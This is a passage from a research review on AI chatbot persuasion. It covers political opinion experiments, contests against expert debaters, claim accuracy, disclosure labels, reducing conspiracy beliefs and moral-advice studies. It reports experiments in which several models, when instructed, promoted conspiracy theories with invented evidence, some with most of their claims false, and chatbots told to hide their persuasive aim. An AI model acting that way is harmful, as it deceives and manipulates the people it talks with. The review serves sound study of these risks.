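For the other issue, the federal minimum wage, participants saw a blank page instead of the video because of a technical fault. Chen and colleagues replaced the missing result with one from their earlier study and adjusted for differences between the two samples. They estimated the video's effect at 5.9 percentage points and the chatbots' at 13.6. This comparison is weaker because it does not rely on random assignment.

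In November 2025 they tested newer models on the same two issues, without a video, which brought the total to 19,145 people and seven models. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok the least. As in the American election experiment, the chatbots moved people more when they argued for the liberal side than for the conservative one. In both cases the two sides faced different audiences, so the difference may be because people who started out conservative were easier to move on these questions, not because the models are better at liberal arguments.

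### Against skilled people

Chatbots that persuade people more than a one-minute video may still be no more persuasive than a skilled human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK chat by text with either an AI or a human about one of ten policies, without telling them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The chatbots were commercial models from 2024 to 2026, given the information prompt from the earlier experiments.

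The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 paid participants competed to change opinions, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies by vote, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically each had about 10,000 conversations.

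| Persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No single human did better than the average AI result. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

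The researchers then invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions, and 43 of them came. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

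The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, when the researchers held a version of it to the debaters' pace and length. Debaters had written an average of 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Models don't reliably follow instructions about length, so the researchers reset each model's word target every day until its average matched the debaters'.

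This makes the humans' typing speed an important condition of the result. To keep AI-written text out of their messages, the platform also stopped them from pasting prepared text and from typing while they waited for a reply. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could have said roughly four times as much in 95 seconds as these debaters typed. The experiment shows that AI beats experts at persuading strangers by text chat, which some campaigns now use to contact voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not test speech, and say that human persuaders might do better or worse on the phone or face to face.

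### Does the number of claims do the persuading?

Both Hackenburg teams attribute their results to the number of checkable claims a persuader makes. For the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o counted the claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Prompts that produced more claims shifted opinions more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between chatbot versions, and for 75% among commercial models.

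The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the full-speed AI. People rated the slowed-down AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, and about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the full-speed AI was no more persuasive than people.

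In the 2025 experiments, a model with web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 78% of the time with other prompts and 62% with the information prompt. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 papers, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

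This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. Rand rejects that idea in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, and Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist interviewed by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that neither paper claims this. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea by telling one model to invent information. The model became no more persuasive, but its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a good test. The election experiments also give weak evidence against the idea. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved its audience less than the pro-Harris chatbot did, though the two audiences were different. These chatbots had instructions to be truthful, and Vargiu and Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature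 Asia (2025), attribute the uneven errors to "imbalances in what the models 'know'".

The 2026 data suggest that listeners don't filter out false claims. True and false claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. How many of a persuader's claims were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". These are only associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign true and false claims, but they still suggest that the people who build and instruct a chatbot have more control over its accuracy than its audience does.

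Chen and colleagues found no average benefit from the same information prompt, which casts doubt on the claim that the volume of information persuades people. In their second experiment, the prompt raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They then had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. How prominently a chatbot used sources, evidence and numbers was not associated with how far people moved. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest association, although a chatbot may well suggest a petition because the person has already started to agree.

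These findings are stronger evidence against prompting a model to use facts than against the idea that making more claims is persuasive. Chen and colleagues rated the prominence of evidence from 1 to 5 and did not count claims, and GPT-5 may have made many claims without being asked. But a campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot can't assume that telling it to use facts will help.

The debaters' results are harder to explain by the number of claims. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, from about three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have kept a clear lead, so the debaters must have persuaded more with each claim or with something else they did. The slowdown also changed the length of the messages, the wait between them and how human the AI seemed, among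 other things, so it doesn't prove that the AI lost its lead because its claims fell from 37 to 12.

Costello and colleagues came closer to varying only the amount of information, though they studied belief in conspiracy theories rather than politics. They told one version of their chatbot to keep its answers as short as possible. It used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.3 points per claim, it should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive. It was instead 2.7 points more persuasive, with a plausible range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The 0.3-point rule therefore does not apply to conspiracy beliefs. A rule on which each further claim adds less than the one before is still possible, because it predicts a smaller loss that the experiment could have missed.

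When the researchers told another version of the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result in Canada and Poland. Chen and colleagues object to this kind of test because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. The objection has some force, since the chatbot without facts switched to stories and appeals to feeling, so the test changed its style as well as removing the facts.

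The evidence best supports a more limited explanation, in which chatbots need specific, relevant claims to have most of their effect, but additional claims past some number add less. Which claims the chatbot picks probably matters as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that more claims might help because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't show which of these is right. An experiment could test this by keeping messages the same length and varying only the number of claims and whether they answer what the person said.

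### Labels and warnings

Lawmakers have mostly responded to AI persuasion by requiring labels. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. A label could weaken persuasion if people trust machines less than they trust human experts.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on 1,601 Americans for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies that get little public attention, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, with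 a plausible range of about 2 points in either direction. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The AI label did reduce persuasion among older readers, by about 3 points compared with the human label.

In an earlier experiment described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI. But people who call an argument unpersuasive may still move towards its conclusion, so Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading.

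Labeling a chatbot as AI also doesn't make it less persuasive in a live conversation, and there the reason is clearer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot that used the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label gave almost all participants no new information, since about 98% knew they were talking to an AI even when nothing said so. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

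A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. In this group, the chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign that had supposedly sent the chatbot, which gives a real campaign a reason not to disclose such instructions voluntarily.

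In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of 3,208 Americans a short notice that people can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate and that a chatbot may present only one side. The notice cut the change in opinion by about half in conversations about housing and other political issues. It worked about as well when it left out which side the chatbot would take, and it did not noticeably lower people's trust in AI in general.

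These warnings worked, while those in the autocomplete experiments did not. This may be because someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing a case can look for flaws in its argument and reply, whereas a slanted suggestion reaches a writer before she has finished forming her own thought. A demand effect could also explain the difference, since people who have just learned that a machine was instructed to manipulate them may not like to admit that it influenced them, and may report less change than there was. Orchinik and Rand partly guard against this in their housing experiment, where the outcome included a choice between two organisations for a $100 donation.

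Warnings may not reduce persuasion on every subject. Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory and detected no drop in persuasion, although their experiment could only have detected a large one.

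## Conversations about conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that argument could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories, so these beliefs were a harder test for chatbots than opinions about college fees or the minimum wage. A conspiracy theory claims that powerful people secretly caused an event, for instance that the American government staged the moon landing or planned the 9/11 attacks. Because most popular conspiracy theories are false, researchers can use them to compare a chatbot that argues for something true with one that argues for something false, which political issues rarely allow.

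### The 2024 experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who gave their theory at least 50. The researchers then gave the model each person's evidence and rating and told it to talk that person out of the theory. Earlier attempts to change such beliefs had often used the same prepared rebuttal for everybody, which may answer evidence that a particular believer never relied on.

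The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies were often hundreds of words long. An active control group talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points further in the treated group than in the control group. Treated participants lost 21% of their initial confidence, compared with 1% for the control group. By the end, 27.4% of treated participants were below the middle of the scale, meaning they thought the theory more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was 12.3 points in a second experiment, which did not include an opening questionnaire on 15 well-known theories that might have prompted some people to endorse one.

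As standardised effects, these shifts are d = 1.15 and d = 0.79, compared with an average of 0.16 across 273 earlier estimates that the researchers cite. Standardising exaggerates the gap because everyone in the analysis started in the upper half of the scale, so their first answers had a standard deviation of only about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25, the same shifts would be about d = 0.7 and d = 0.5, which are still large effects.

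The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again ten days and two months after the conversation, and detected no change from the ratings given right after it. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Each conversation dealt with one theory, but belief in the 15 well-known theories also fell, by 3.1 points on average, while it rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Among theories that a person had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group, and a gap of 5.3 points remained after two months. Some people apparently became a little more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general. In the second experiment, treated participants were also more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people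 who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of it did not change reliably, but few had been willing at the start.

A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 of the model's claims true and one misleading, compared with 81% accuracy for the political chatbots. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on people. The chatbot did not detectably lower their belief, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion.

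The published numbers contained errors. In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers while a journal investigates. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a mistake in merging code had put extra rows into the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. Belief still falls by about 20%, and the fall is still present after two months, but the more detailed figures above come from the original paper and may shift slightly. Independent replication is more reassuring than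 a reanalysis by the same team, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

### Why researchers expected facts to fail

Costello told Neuroscience News that he was "quite surprised at first" by the result. Influential theories hold that people adopt conspiracy beliefs to meet psychological needs, such as control, certainty, safety or a sense of being special. Others stress loyalty to a group. On either account, believers have reasons unrelated to evidence for keeping their beliefs, and will find some way to dismiss a good counterargument, perhaps by treating it as part of the plot. Both accounts therefore predict that facts will have almost no effect, especially on people whose conspiracy theory matters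 most to them.

The 2024 results contradict the strong version of that prediction, because even people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by 5.8 points. That shift is well under half the average effect, which fits a weaker version in which needs make people harder, but not impossible, to persuade.

Many participants may also have had little at stake. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most common subject in the 2024 data was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, at about 15%, while health theories made up about 8%. Few people's sense of security depends on who killed Kennedy. However, the chatbot also reduced belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 American election (by 10.6 points) and about COVID-19 (by 11.8 points), which people were still arguing over. *Dialogues on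 Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud, and found that belief fell most among those who had held it most strongly.

Psychological needs may still explain why people adopt a conspiracy theory, even if evidence can later change their minds. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought it was too early to rule out meeting those needs as a complement to the chatbot's approach. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also accept that needs play some role, and note that they did not test people who take part in conspiracy groups or events.

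Factual arguments had some success in reducing belief in conspiracy theories before chatbots, so the main thing to explain in 2024 was the size of the chatbots' effect. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016), 813 Hungarians received either rational arguments against conspiracy theories, ridicule of the believers, or an appeal to empathy with the people the theories blame. Only the arguments and the ridicule lowered belief. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis of many such studies, which found that fact-checking and alternative explanations produce modest reductions in belief.

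### Which part of the conversation matters

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which removal would weaken its effect. Belief fell by 10.9 points with the standard version, 11.6 when the model was told to inform people and not to persuade them, and 11.9 when the exchange was presented to participants as a debate. Whether people rated their theory before or after writing out their evidence made no detectable difference, so the effect does not come from people noticing holes in their own reasoning as they type.

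Only the chatbot version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker. It made about 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Its appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11, worked poorly, as the appeal to empathy had in Hungary ten years earlier.

Each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the chatbot's effect. The experiment therefore shows that none of the other features accounts for most of that effect, but a warmer tone or an appearance of neutrality could still add a few points. Because the instruction to avoid evidence removed specific facts, named sources and logical argument at once, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

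A second experiment used the newer GPT-5.2. Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points in a control group that discussed something else. A single message answering the person's own evidence had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, so the back-and-forth adds a modest amount at most. Among people whose friends and family mostly shared the theory, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group.

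People might defer to a machine that they take to be impartial. People who trusted AI more moved further, but when Costello and colleagues pooled this experiment with the two from 2024, those with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. Two other teams tested the idea directly by changing who participants thought they were talking to, and their results differed.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk to GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points with either label. Of those told that they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. Beliefs that experts reject but that involve no plot, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by only about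 5 points.

Ballot and colleagues ran a similar test with theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.1 points when people knew that their partner was an AI, and nearly twice as far when they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. People saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could only affect the groups with a human label. Those 87 were similar to the rest in age, education and initial beliefs, but they may have been more suspicious by temperament and so harder to persuade. Boissin and colleagues found no difference between the labels whether or not they included the doubters. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their results differed because health matters more to people personally, and because the public had grown warier of chatbots by the time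 they collected their data. Neither team found that people were more persuaded when they knew their partner was an AI.

Replications have extended the result to very new and very old theories. A chatbot can draw on decades of rebuttals when arguing about the moon landing, but on hardly any in the first days after a shooting. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments run soon after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Short conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories about both events. An earlier version of the paper covered only the attempt on Trump, with 789 participants and five-turn conversations.

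Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found the same effect for conspiracy theories that have fed prejudice for centuries. People who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably. Hopkins and colleagues found that arguments fitted to people's information and arguments fitted to their values worked equally well, and that both worked better than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Both kinds of argument also included fact-checks, so the study does not show that appeals to values work without them.

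Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in most of these replications. The main evidence from other researchers is Ballot and colleagues' experiment and the two at Dartmouth. Belief fell in all three, although it fell less than in the 2024 study for COVID-19 and with an AI label.

### Chatbots told to promote a theory

The same method can spread a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. Starting with undecided people makes the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. A fact-checking system classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

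In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in either direction. The first used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the ordinary version. The third also used the ordinary version but required it to argue only with accurate and truthful claims. The fourth compared four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. There was no control group, but people in earlier control groups had hardly changed their views.

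| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
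| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When instructed to promote the theory, the ordinary GPT-4o tried to do so in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. One participant initially gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government uses chemtrails (supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft) to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, the participant rated the claim 99.

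GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in most of the others and refused outright in some. The people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince ended up believing their theory 14 points less.

Everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot then read that it might have lied and had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. The participant with the chemtrail theory ended at 10. These were close to the best possible conditions for a correction, since participants had been warned about the first chatbot and the second conversation came within minutes, with a model that had the whole earlier conversation. People convinced by a real propaganda bot would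 rarely have any of these advantages. Because the researchers owed participants an immediate correction, nobody knows whether a belief promoted in this way would last for two months, as the doubts in the 2024 study did.

### Whether true claims have an advantage

People in these experiments resisted misleading arguments no better, on average, than sound ones. They rated the arguments of the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and more informative, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This is probably partly because the chatbot agreed with a suspicion they already had. People also cannot check dozens of claims during a five- or ten-minute chat. A friendly manner may make them even less skeptical. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a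 Penn State experiment in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was wrong.

A chatbot arguing for a true claim has better evidence to work with, and this advantage appears when neither side may lie. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate barely changed how well it argued against conspiracy theories, but cut the effect of arguing for them from 11.9 points to 4.6. Roughly 3 of the 7 lost points came from conversations in which the model, limited to accurate facts, failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it. The other 4 were lost because the model made a weaker case even when it did argue for the theory, with only 64% of the earlier effect.

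A chatbot can still mislead with accurate statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Researchers call this paltering, and a fact-checker going claim by claim would find little to correct. It is probably why chatbots promoting conspiracy theories still raised belief by 4.6 points when instructed to be accurate. Even with the ordinary GPT-4o, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average.

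Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing the largest changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. One explanation is that a single fact can disprove a theory but not prove one. For instance, some people think the moon landing was staged because the American flag seems to wave without wind, and one chatbot answered that the flag hung from a horizontal rod. But the scale also makes large falls easier than large rises. People started at 55 on average. Only those who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, while anyone who started at 40 or above could fall by that much.

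The difference was much clearer in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Grok or Gemini promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour of it rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance. The difference appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. The researchers think people hesitate to share something they are unsure of because being wrong in public damages their reputation.

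People's starting positions may again explain some of this gap. Nearly a quarter of them, if not more, must have been willing to post in favour of their theory at the outset, since that many stopped being willing, and a promoting chatbot could not make them newly willing. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers would not ask people to spread conspiracy theories online.

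## Moral advice from chatbots

In most experiments, people have changed their moral judgments after advice from a chatbot, and about as much as after advice from a human. They have done so even though people say they dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, and even though a chatbot has less evidence to offer on moral questions than on factual ones. Nobody can check whether a man may break a promise to his uncle to earn an extra $100 in the way a fact-checker can check a claim about the moon landing.

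### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Later studies build on an experiment that used the trolley problem, which philosophers have argued over since the 1960s. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much good it does overall, tend to accept the sacrifice in both versions. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, object to using the stranger as a means of saving the others. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the stranger.

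In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time. Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each participant, who then judged either the switch or the bridge dilemma. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. They randomly assigned 1,851 Americans to 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two advisors and three versions of each answer.

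In the bridge dilemma, 63% of people who read advice from ChatGPT to push the stranger said that pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice not to. When the same texts were attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. Judgments of the switch dilemma also followed the advice, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The effect of ChatGPT's advice was 3.8 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) in the switch dilemma and 5.4 times in the bridge dilemma. For the moral advisor, the figures were 3.7 and 9.9.

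The main weakness is that the researchers analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who, after making their judgment, correctly answered two questions about who had given the advice and what it had been. The researchers had set this rule in advance, but because it selected people after random assignment, the groups compared may no longer have been alike. People who skimmed the transcript probably ignored the advice and also failed the questions, so excluding them makes the average effect look larger. Some people who rejected the advice may also have been excluded because they misremembered it as matching their own judgment. If the advice had no effect on the other 59%, and similar shares passed in each group, the 38-point gap for ChatGPT in the bridge dilemma would shrink to about 16 points among everyone who saw the advice. The real gap is probably between 16 and 38 points.

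Krügel and colleagues also conclude that people underestimate how much the advice influences them, because 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. A 38-point gap means that at least 38 people in 100 would follow whichever advice they got. About half of them would already have agreed with the advice they received, so only about 19 in 100 will have switched. That is close to the 20% who said the advice had made a difference.

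The judgments that people said they would have made on their own are better evidence. These differed with the advice people had read about as much as their real judgments did, except in the bridge dilemma with the moral advisor, where the gap narrowed. If participants could discount the advice, there would have been no difference. So roughly as many people admitted to being influenced as actually were, but often they were not the same people, or they were wrong about the direction of the influence. Participants in the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues also misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's. Participants thought others were easier to sway, with only 67% expecting other people to have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

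### A recommendation without an argument

ChatGPT can give reasons for its advice, unlike a simple program that prints "push" or "don't push". Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the reasons mattered. In May 2023 they repeated the bridge dilemma with two of the old transcripts. Some participants read the whole answer, and others only the sentence with the recommendation. The analysis again covered only the 1,269 people who passed the comprehension questions.

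| Experiment and advisor | What participants read | Pushing is right, if advised to push | Pushing is right, if advised not to | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, moral advisor | Advice with arguments | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | Advice with arguments | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 2023, moral advisor | Advice with arguments | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| 2023, ChatGPT | Advice with arguments | 70% | 27% | 43 |
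| 2023, moral advisor | Recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| 2023, ChatGPT | Recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The bare recommendation moved people at least as far as the reasoned answer. Krügel and colleagues think that people find a dilemma unpleasant, take any advice that gets them out of it, and look for justifications afterwards. They support this with ratings from people who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their advisor lower on moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor, but they found the same text more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when it included arguments). The researchers think that people who have followed a source without authority make up for this by thinking better of what it wrote. A simpler explanation is that people expect little from a chatbot, so a sensible paragraph from one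 impresses them more.

Most people refuse to push the stranger in ordinary surveys, but here 78% approved of it after a single unexplained sentence recommending it. This may partly be a demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think is wanted, since the question was about imaginary people and their answers had no consequences for them. A recommendation without arguments makes the wanted answer as clear as one with arguments.

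### Judgments that did not move

Neither experiment included a group without advice, so it is unclear which of the two recommendations moved people. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, first asked 111 people in Japan for their judgments without any advice. Of these, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Three weeks later, 1,814 other people answered after reading advice written by GPT-4 and presented as coming from ChatGPT or from an expert. Their judgments followed the advice in the switch dilemma but not reliably in the bridge dilemma, where the American effect had been large. Ikeda suggests that judgments rooted in strong negative emotion, such as horror at pushing someone to his death, resist advice.

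About 113 people saw each version of the advice, which is plenty to detect a gap of 38 points, but a gap of 16 would have been much easier to miss. Ikeda kept everyone in the analysis, so the American study's comprehension check may account for part of the disagreement. The advice texts and the countries also differed. The people without advice are a weaker comparison than a real control group because they took part in a separate survey that included other questions.

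Ikeda's participants also followed advice on non-moral questions, such as whether to choose a male surgeon with 20 years of experience or a female surgeon with 30. People who find decisions hard and keep second-guessing them followed advice more, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert, but trust in AI made no difference. This fits the idea that people take advice to escape a difficult choice.

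Studies also differ on which kind of advice changes people's judgments. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation with four experiments, tested nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others and found that deontological advice reliably changed judgments, while utilitarian advice had little effect. The experiments by Krügel and colleagues suggest the opposite. If their American participants were like most people and would have refused to push the stranger without advice, nearly all the change must have come from the utilitarian advice to push him. Advice often changes verdicts on trolley problems, but these studies don't yet make it possible to predict which verdicts it will change.

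### Smaller, everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas that someone might bring to a chatbot, rather than trolley problems. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma has an altruistic option (here, keeping the promise) and an egoistic one (taking the money), and participants marked what should be done on a 100-point slider.

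In their first experiment, 189 people in the UK judged six such dilemmas, each after reading four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT wrote the advice and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice. The named author made no detectable difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a difference of around 10 points between the two named authors. It therefore supports the claim that they have equal influence only when combined with the larger studies.

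The second experiment recorded judgments before and after the advice, which the trolley experiments had not done. Its 490 participants first asked a chatbot named AdviceAI for advice on problems of their own choosing. The researchers had secretly set up the chatbot to be either helpful or useless. For example, the useless version told someone whose teammates were not doing their share of the work to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version's quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful version. Then both versions gave the same sensible advice about the laptop or a used car.

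The chatbot's bad record did not make its advice measurably less persuasive. Among people who had encountered the helpful version, egoistic advice moved judgments by about 18 points and altruistic advice by about 6. Part of that difference comes from the scale, since most people start on the altruistic side and have more room to move toward egoism. People may also welcome permission to do what suits them. A chatbot offers something similar when it approves of a user's own conduct, which a later section covers.

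### Convinced or deferring

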